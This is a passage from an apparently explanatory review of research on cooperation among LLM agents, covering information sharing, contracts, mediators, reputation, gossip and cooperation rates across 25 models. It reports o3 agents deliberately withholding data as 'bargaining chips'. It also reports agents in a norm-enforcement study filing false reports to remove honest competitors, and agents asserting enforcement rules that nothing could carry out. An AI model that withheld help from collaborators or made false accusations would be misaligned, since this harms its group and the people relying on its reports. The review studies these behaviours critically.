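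The data are therefore consistent with a strong tendency for better models to do better, a strong tendency for them to do worse, or no tendency at all. If the correlation stayed at 0.16, it would take 29 models to rule out a true correlation of 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the eight models are independent draws from a wider population, but four come from OpenAI and two from Google, so they probably provide less information than eight independent models would.

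The correlation also concerns total output, which combines ability and willingness. If more capable models were better at organising their work but less willing to share, the two effects could cancel out. The study does establish the narrower claim that a high general ranking does not guarantee good teamwork, because o3 is a clear counterexample.

### What the agents wrote about withholding

The best evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose comes from its own explanations. Every reply had to include a "private thoughts" field explaining the agent's strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's entries, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

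The o3 agents often wrote as if they were in a market. One described a piece of data as "a great bargaining chip" because its value was 100, apparently mistaking that number for a price. The number is only the content of the data, like a sales figure, and the reward for a task doesn't depend on the numbers that go into it.

Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". This may reflect a second misunderstanding. The prompt describes how to "transfer" information but does not state that the sender keeps a copy. An agent that expected to lose a piece would have a reason to keep it, at least while its own tasks required it. It could have learned otherwise by noticing that pieces it had sent were still on its list. But some of o3's apparent unwillingness may come from unclear rules, and the experiment would have been cleaner if the prompt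 had stated that senders keep a copy.

Searching for phrases is also a crude way to detect intentions. For example, the word "leverage" counts as a sign of defection even if the agent means only that it will use something. The agents write the entries as explanations for the experimenter, and these may differ from the longer reasoning that a model such as o3 produces before it answers. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the entries may justify choices rather than cause them.

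The search found these phrases in only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's entries, although the model completed just 27 tasks per run in the runs they came from. These can't be the baseline runs, where it averaged 103. The agents almost never described their low output as a decision to withhold, which fits the other signs that o3-mini's problem was at least partly competence. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless tell general readers that "many refused" to help. That is a fair description of what some o3 agents wrote, but it goes too far for o3-mini.

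### Protocols, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues separately tested three simple remedies. The first was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit at once. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared. The third hid other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier private thoughts. The table shows tasks completed per run, where perfect play is 204.

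| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

According to the paper, protocols help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that lack willingness. The o3 results fit this explanation, since the bonus nearly tripled its output and the protocol nearly doubled it. The GPT-5-mini results do not fit, because the model looked unwilling in the automated variants but the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the clearest lack of competence, but the protocol raised its output by only a fifth.

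These remedies don't separate ability from willingness well, because each can affect both. The protocol tells agents to send what others request, so it is partly an instruction to cooperate. The bonus rewards selfish agents for sharing, but it also signals that sharing matters, and if it counts as company revenue, it gives agents devoted to the group a new reason to share. With the bonus, o3's response rate rose only from 60 to 69 per cent, while the percentage of finished tasks that it submitted rose from 45 to 77. Much of its improvement therefore came from submitting finished tasks, which the bonus did not reward.

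Hiding information had the least consistent effect. GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled, though only to 12 per cent of perfect play, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' revenues may make weaker cooperators competitive, while stronger ones use the same figures to coordinate. But the condition also removed the agents' earlier thoughts, so a shorter, less distracting prompt could explain some of the gains.

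The practical result is still encouraging because many of these failures, whatever their cause, were not fixed properties of the models. A few sentences of instruction roughly doubled the output of two models, and a small payment raised o3's output even more.

### Later tests of ability and willingness

Other experiments show competence more clearly. In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two agents each receive half of the information needed to solve a puzzle and must find one joint answer. Neither agent has its own score to protect. The study compared each pair's score with that of a single agent given all the information, using 32 puzzles and 11 models. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success when they worked in pairs.

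Sun and colleagues report that this loss always shrinks as capability rises. However, their chart orders the models by the size of their loss, so it would show a steady decline whether or not capability mattered. The pairs' scores are better evidence. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, and two copies of the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35. Failed pairs often invented facts, did not ask each other for missing ones, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these mistakes recovered about 38 per cent of the loss. These are failures of competence, so the result is not evidence of whether more capable models will share when they have separate goals.

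*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the agents. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing only a few inputs. In the main comparison, all five worked on the same functions, so they could all benefit from pooling their data. The prompt mentioned a message board where agents could post without losing points, but it did not tell them to use it, or even that other agents existed.

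Among the 13 models, those that did better alone tended to post more messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna posted none, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7 per run, GPT-6.1 Sol about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 35. Yet Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all posted nothing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29 messages and Claude Fable 5.1 only about 5, although the two scored similarly when working alone. Argon also gained the most from the board, with its average score rising from 0.63 to 0.94.

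The two experiments test different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier pattern, in which OpenAI's models shared the least and Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best. Eichhorn and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own score, and an agent that posts its data may get useful data back. Frequent posting can therefore show that a model is competent at recognising a beneficial exchange. An agent that does not know of any readers has little reason to post, so its silence is not a refusal to share.

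A model can also identify the right choice when asked and still not make it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), five models played a game in which group members contribute money to avert a possible shared loss. When asked in separate calls, several models ranked the options correctly and changed their ranking as the risk changed, but in the game they kept contributing the same amount. Most gave about their fair share even when there was no risk to avert, so they erred by giving too much, unlike Borah's kings, who took too much despite knowing better.

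Free help is also the easiest case, and much useful help takes some effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) introduces a game in which an agent must pay to obtain information for another. It separately measures whether the agent obtains the information, whether it passes it on, and whether the recipient uses it. Running a version of this test on several sizes of model from each developer could show whether more capable models are more or less willing to help when help isn't free.

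## Contracts, mediators and reputation: whether stronger models make better use of institutions

In a social dilemma, unlike in the information-sharing task, a selfish agent can gain by refusing to help. People often deal with such conflicts through institutions like contracts and public ratings, which change what a selfish person gains by defecting. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore cooperate once an institution makes cooperation more rewarding. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval, a set of tests published in 2026, to compare how well four such institutions work for language models.

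They tested GPT-4o from May 2024 and four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model. They ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, for six entrants in total. The models played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs shown at the start, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the first player entrusts the money and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own total points.

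### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, so a round is followed by four more on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a partner that never forgives gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each later round.

Under the reputation mechanism, agents change partners every round and see what the new partner did in its last few games. One version shows only the partner's own games. The other also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done, so an agent can tell a justified punishment from a selfish defection.

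A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its choice, using rules that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so nobody can exploit an agent that delegates. If one player has delegated, the other earns 2 points by also delegating and 1 by defecting.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both players sign one under which anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. The prisoner's dilemma then has these payoffs:

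| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **First player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the cooperator's 0 points become 2 and the defector's 3 become 1. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is strictly dominant. Any payment above 1 point has this effect. A selfish player also has a reason to sign, because without the contract both players would defect and get 1 point each.

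The agents write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one, all vote, and the players then face only the winning proposal. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this holds from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players would never reach. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can achieve that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same is true under repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough. For the simpler version of reputation, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, players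 play the preferred outcome, accept only a mediator or contract that produces it, and go back to the original equilibrium if anybody deviates.

But the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. If everyone else rejects every contract and defects, a selfish player does best to defect too, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Only an experiment can show which equilibrium language models reach.

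### The same models without an institution

Without a mechanism, the 2025 models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in about 80 per cent of decisions.

Earlier studies attributed low cooperation to reasoning, but recent models without reasoning also defect. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on reasoning text that earlier models produced. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning was the only recent model that gave its decisions with no written steps. Qwen3-30B also ran without reasoning, but it was prompted to think step by step.

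The instruction to maximise points may explain more. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, which set no such goal, Qwen3-30B with extended thinking off cooperated in all 100 runs. The two tests also differed in other ways, since the model in CoopEval was a later version and wrote out its reasoning. Still, an agent told to maximise its own points should defect in these games when it plays once, so the baseline partly measures how well models follow that instruction.

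GPT-4o's cooperation may not be goodwill either. Agents in CoopEval submit a probability for each action, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was better whatever the other players did, yet mixed its choices to "stay unpredictable". A model that hedges because it only partly understands a game will look more cooperative than one that solves the game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that a later version of GPT-4o also randomised between cooperating and defecting.

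### How much each mechanism recovered

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first column of figures below shows the average over all four games, and the last column shows the same measure after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Gain recovered, four games | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Gain recovered after selection |
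|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | 41% | 17% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

The gains are measured in payoffs, which do not generally show how often players cooperated. In two of the games, however, the cooperation rate can be calculated from the average payoff, because every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the group's total: 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma and half a point in the public goods game. Contract payments do not affect the calculation because they only move points between players. The two middle columns give the cooperation rates calculated from the published averages. Under repetition and reputation, these rates give later rounds less weight. As a check, GPT-4o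 made a sixth of the decisions in the baseline and cooperated in about half of them, which alone would produce a cooperation rate of about 8 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Nearly all the cooperation in the baseline therefore came from GPT-4o.

In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts worked almost equally well. In the traveller's dilemma, also a two-player game, repetition recovered 36 per cent of the possible gain, mediation 67 per cent and contracts 71 per cent. Much of contracts' lead in the overall average comes from the three-player public goods game, where cooperation under repetition fell to a third. In that game, as in the larger groups that Willis and colleagues tested, a player can't punish one defector without hurting everyone else.

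Reputation did worst in both games, and the models used it in ways that made little strategic sense. Across the games, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. When agents saw only the partner's own record in the prisoner's dilemma, the implied cooperation rate fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, even though a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable.

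Tewolde, discussing the results in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the difference comes from how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new incentives, whereas a reputation system leaves the agent to interpret another agent's history and guess how others will interpret its own. This would explain why the fuller record did worse than the simple one, although Vallinder and Hughes found that a longer chain of past behaviour helped in their donor game. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed norm might do better.

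### What selection does to the population

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics, a standard model of how a population shifts towards whatever earns more. Each of the six entrants starts with an equal share of the users. If *x* is one model's share and *u* its average payoff against the current population, its share in the next step is

*x* × exp(0.1 × *u*) / *S*

where *S* is the sum of *x* × exp(0.1 × *u*) over all the models, so that the shares still add up to 1. The process runs for 1,000 steps, which makes small advantages decisive. A model that steadily earns 0.05 points more than another grows about 150 times as large relative to it. Unlike the Moran process in the strategy-writing experiments, this calculation involves no luck in who copies whom.

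Without a mechanism, GPT-4o loses points to the defectors and disappears from the population. The defectors then have nobody left to exploit, and the group's gain falls from 7 to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediation or contracts, pairs that cooperate reliably earn more than pairs that don't, so users move towards models that earn more when paired with each other. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but the second-lowest after selection, once the models it had profited from were less common.

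This process reuses payoffs from games already played and changes only how common each model is, so no model learns anything. A figure of 100 per cent therefore means that at least one of the six models cooperates almost perfectly with itself or with the other survivors, and that users who choose models for their high payoffs would end up using it. The result is still useful because it shows that competition among users would shift the mix of the same six models in opposite directions depending on the rules they play under.

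### Old and new models change places

The trend from older to newer models also depends on the rules. The table shows each model's average payoff in the mixed population, again scaled so that 1.00 is the payoff from universal cooperation.

| Model | None | Reputation, own record | Reputation, fuller record | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
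| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |

GPT-4o cooperated most without a mechanism and earned the least. With repetition, mediation or contracts it again earned the least, but this time because it failed to cooperate when doing so would have raised its payoff. Both GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often declined to delegate to the winning mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues say both occasionally defected under contracts. Comparing GPT-4o with the newer models would therefore suggest that cooperation falls with capability when there is no mechanism, but rises with it when there is a mediator.

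We would expect this if newer models are simply better at pursuing the goal in the prompt. They choose whichever of cooperating or defecting earns more, so whether newer models cooperate more or less depends on the institution, and the trend is weak evidence of how cooperative they are by disposition.

Qwen3-30B helps separate the effect of a model's age from that of its ability, because it is recent but small. In games without institutions, it defects like the other recent models. With a mediator, its results fall between those of GPT-4o and the larger models. Any recent model seems to recognize easily that defection gives the higher payoff in a one-shot game, while using a mediator well takes more ability. Extended reasoning does not seem to be the ability that matters, since the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same with repetition and mediation.

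Reputation doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did about as well as the newer models or better, and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash came last. A high payoff also doesn't always mean that a model is cooperative, because a model that exploits its partners earns more than one that cooperates with them. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash earned more than it would have if every model had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers found "overly nice" at times, earned much less than the other large models.

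These comparisons are rough. Each match-up ran three times, and Claude's score with contracts has a standard error of 0.29. Claude and GPT-5.2 used low reasoning settings, so the results may understate what they can do. Most importantly, GPT-4o is the only older model, and its tendency to randomise could account for much of the gap.

Strong models can also help weaker ones, since the vote lets the whole group use the best proposal, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to establish cooperation. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the points, whatever the others did. In the trust game, 83 per cent of Claude's proposals did this for the cooperative actions, compared with between half and two-thirds for the other models.

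### Gossip among strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a separate experiment on a form of reputation that is easier for models to use. Agents played a donor game in which each agent alternated between giving and receiving, and no pair met twice. When gossip was allowed, each recipient posted a public message about the donor after the donor's decision, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

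A selfish agent that gives now loses the cost *c* of its gift. If the good report leads another agent to give to it in the next round, it gains a larger benefit *b*, which is worth *γb* now if it values the next round at a fraction *γ* of the present one. Giving is therefore worthwhile when *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, provided that others reward givers. Without gossip, nobody else learns what a donor did, so a selfish agent should never give. The table shows cooperation rates with *γ* = 0.99 and no last round.

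| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models and conclude that these models respond to incentives and are not inherently less cooperative. The results support that conclusion but don't show that reasoning models make better use of gossip. With gossip, the four reasoning models averaged 85 per cent and the four chat models averaged 87. The labels are also doubtful, because "Instruct" usually marks a version without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the cleanest comparison, and switching its thinking on made little difference either way.

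The reasoning models and the chat models differed more when the agents knew which round was the last. Backward induction then rules out cooperation among selfish players. The reasoning models mostly defected, even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept giving.

Gossip may have succeeded where CoopEval's reputation systems struggled because the messages include a judgement. An agent that reads criticism of a donor does not have to work out from a list of moves whether the donor behaved badly. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 without telling the agents which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the researchers explained the signal, several models did worse than they had with gossip.

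### When nobody guarantees enforcement

In CoopEval, a program carries out every contract, so no agent can refuse to pay or lie about what it did, and the mediator always follows its published rules. These guarantees may be the main reason for the good results. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

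Institutions that rely on the agents themselves to punish defectors have a poorer record. Some reasoning models in the public goods study mostly avoided the group with sanctions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to take points from one another, and contributions fell slightly at every model size. Agents punished hardly any more after others had punished them. The larger models did not benefit from this institution, which suggests that stronger models are not always better at using institutions.

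Agents also seem unlikely to create such punishments. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that groups of agents agreed on in discussion with rules that an outside optimisation process evolved. The process produced a rule under which agents spend their own tokens to punish anyone who contributed too little. One group of agents instead required a tiny minimum contribution and stated that shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted", although nothing in the simulation could adjust them. The laws in Rehm's fishery had more force because the program executed them.

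Agents can also turn enforcement against honest competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery, where agents could report one another for breaking the rules. In the main test, half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had further trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. Under the simplest system, every report removed the agent it named. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an overfisher also protected their own catch.

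A system that tracked each reporter's reliability held up better. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3, and reports from agents with low scores count for less. If *v* is the number of an agent's reports that a checking model confirmed and *f* the number that it rejected, the score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *k* sets how heavily false reports count. With *k* at 3, a new agent's score falls to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two, while one accurate report raises it only to 3/4. Because each false report costs more than the last, an agent can't keep its influence by mixing true reports with false ones. This system came first or second among the five that Ye and Steinhardt tested in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. They did not compare stronger with weaker models, so it remains open whether more capable agents would find ways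 around it.

Even a meaningless signal can lead agents to cooperate. In the experiments on similarity scores, the researchers told agents that a score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much as they did to a score based on moral dilemmas. Anyone who can supply a high score can exploit such an agent by getting it to cooperate and then defecting against it.

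## Twenty-five models from seven developers: generation, size and training compared

To separate the effects of generation, size and training, a study needs several models from each of several developers, all playing the same games. Affonso ran the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 25 models, the newest from early 2026: eight from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

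### The games and the prompt

The models played 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. The prompt describes the payoffs in words and states the current round and the total number of rounds. The two options are labeled with neutral letters, and the program shuffles the order of the letters every round. The sample prompt doesn't give the model a goal.

Ten of the games count towards the cooperation rate: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, a shared resource, a restaurant bill that the diners split equally, and a choice of whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Not all of these measure cooperation well. In the shared-resource game, each player keeps what it takes unless the total exceeds 70 units, in which case everyone gets nothing. Taking less than a fair share therefore benefits nobody unless another player takes the rest. In the bar game, the better choice depends on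 how many others go, so neither option is always the selfish one.

Two of the prisoner's dilemmas have a different flaw. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) explains that in a repeated dilemma, the combined payoff when one player exploits the other must be less than when both cooperate. Otherwise the players do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points in all four versions, but in the harshest one a lone defector earns 7 and its victim nothing. Players who alternate would average 3.5 points a round, more than steady cooperators, yet their cooperation rate would be only 50 per cent. In another version, where the lone defector earns 6, players who alternate earn the same average as those who cooperate.

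### Similar skill, different cooperation

Cooperation rates ran from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37 per cent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less in their rates of successful coordination, which ran from 0.62 to 0.85, and in their scores for strategic depth, which ran from 0.54 to 0.90.

Affonso measures this spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, the paper instead reports a 48-fold difference between the highest and lowest rates, which looks large partly because the lowest is so close to zero. The 25 published rates give a coefficient of about 0.52 for cooperation, roughly five times the figure for strategic depth. The strategic skill these games test explains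 little of the difference in cooperation.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Affonso reports that over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's. The OpenAI figures mix two size classes, so the table groups the three largest developers' models by size class. "Scripts" are simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

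| Size class | Cooperation rate, oldest model first | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% | Models and scripts |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% | Models and scripts |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | Scripts only |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% | Models and scripts |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% | Scripts only |
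| Anthropic Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% | Models and scripts |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% | Scripts only |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% | Scripts only |

The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models is real, since it appears in both the Mini and the Nano class. But Affonso's 33-fold decline compares a Mini with a Nano, and the Nano models cooperated less than the Minis within each generation. A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that cooperates about one-eighth as often and defects just under twice as often. Affonso's warning that it would defect 33 times as often is wrong. Cooperation did not decline steadily among OpenAI's larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 recovered most of the difference.

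Affonso takes GPT-5.4's higher rate as a sign that cooperation grows with size within a generation, but reasoning settings could also explain the difference. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 does no extended reasoning unless the user asks for it. GPT-5 Mini also has adjustable reasoning, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives GPT-5 Mini's results at the "high" setting. Affonso lists both as non-thinking models and does not report a reasoning setting for either, so GPT-5 Mini may have reasoned before each move while GPT-5.4 did not.

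However, cooperation rates differed by less than 6 points in each of Affonso's three comparisons of models with and without reasoning. So reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4, though none of the models compared was from OpenAI.

Google's rise is the clearest generational trend in the study, because all three Flash models belong to one size class and met the same kinds of opponent. However, its low starting point did not hold in other studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3 per cent of the time here but in 96 of 100 runs of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, where it played 20 rounds against scripted partners, it cooperated more than GPT-4o, which averaged 42.9 per cent. With either of those prompts, Google's cooperation rate might have started high and then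 stayed level or fallen. The rise also did not extend to the Pro class, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

### Small models met harsher opponents

Anthropic's models show the clearest link between size and cooperation. The small model, Haiku 4.5, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and the larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70 per cent. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent cooperative norms.

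But Affonso tested the small and large models differently. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another, copies of themselves and scripts, five times for each combination of game and opponent. To save money, the nine frontier models played only against scripts, once per combination. They completed between 56 cooperation games (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 90 (GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), so even the frontier models may not have faced the same opponents. Affonso says in the methods that each generational comparison uses only one of these two designs, but the comparisons of Haiku with Opus and of GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5.4 mix them.

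Scripted opponents make it easy for a cooperative player to keep cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, eight of the 13 scripts keep cooperating with anyone who never defects. A player using tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 78 per cent of its rounds against the full set, but in only about 55 per cent if its opponents cooperated half the time. The same strategy can therefore produce a cooperation rate more than 20 percentage points higher in one design than in the other.

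The published data show that opponents did differ in this way. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds and Haiku 4.5's in 50 per cent. Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated after each kind of move:

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |

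If both models met opponents that cooperated half the time, these rates suggest that Opus's expected cooperation rate would be about 49 per cent (0.5 × 92.8 + 0.5 × 4.5) and Haiku's about 37 per cent. The gap would shrink from 32 points to 12. If the opponents of both cooperated 72 per cent of the time, the gap would be 17 points.

The correction may go too far, because opponents cooperated partly in response to the model's own cooperation. Opus would presumably have drawn more cooperation than Haiku from the same opponents. Haiku returned cooperation less reliably than Opus, so some difference between them remains whichever opponents they meet. Affonso's data also include games between the cheaper models and scripts, and comparing only those games would settle much of the question.

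A model makes its first move before seeing how its opponent behaves. All four larger Claude models cooperated in every first round, Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9 per cent and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4 per cent. Opponents' behaviour therefore can't explain the difference between the most and least cooperative models. The paper's table of results by round leaves out Haiku, so it doesn't allow a comparison between Haiku and Anthropic's larger models.

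A later experiment shows that the kind of opponent can change how strongly a prompt's presentation affects cooperation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves and against four scripts. They gave the models a strategic persona and changed only how the prompt presented it. In self-play, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell 75 points, from 98.2 per cent with a plain presentation to 23.0 per cent with a descriptive one. Against the scripts, the same change moved its cooperation by 27 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive in self-play, while DeepSeek V3.2 was more sensitive against scripts.

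Affonso's prompts contain no personas, so these effects don't carry over directly. But how a persona was presented changed Haiku 4.5's cooperation in self-play by up to 77.7 points, more than the 70 points between Affonso's most and least cooperative models. Affonso planned to vary the framing and goals but did not do so at scale, so the ranking of the 25 models comes from one way of presenting the games.

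### Does the developer predict cooperation best?

Affonso states that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation, and cites a supplementary table. The table gives only averages for each developer and has no figures for the other three factors. Its average for Anthropic, 55.2 per cent, also does not match the 60.2 per cent average of the six published rates.

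The 25 rates allow a rough test of the claim. Grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in their cooperation, but assigning them to seven groups at random would account for about 25 per cent on average, and the difference is not statistically significant. Separating the nine frontier models from the other sixteen accounts for 36 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent by chance. The models in the two groups differ in both size and opponents, so this does not prove that size matters most, but the published figures give no reason to rank the developer first.

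The developer effect also comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Among the other 19 models, the developer accounts for about 11 per cent of the variance, less than the 28 per cent expected by chance. Affonso found something similar in the models' written reasoning, using a score from −1 to 1. The score is high when a model's wording resembles that of its developer's other models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, so OpenAI's models resembled other companies' models more than they resembled one another.

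There is good support for the narrower claim that Claude models cooperate more than other frontier models. All nine frontier models played against scripts, and the four Claude models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while the other five cooperated between 23.0 and 56.2 per cent. Anthropic's training is a plausible cause, and Affonso suggests that the company's method of training models on written principles may explain the difference. But the study didn't vary training, so we can't tell which part of the process mattered.

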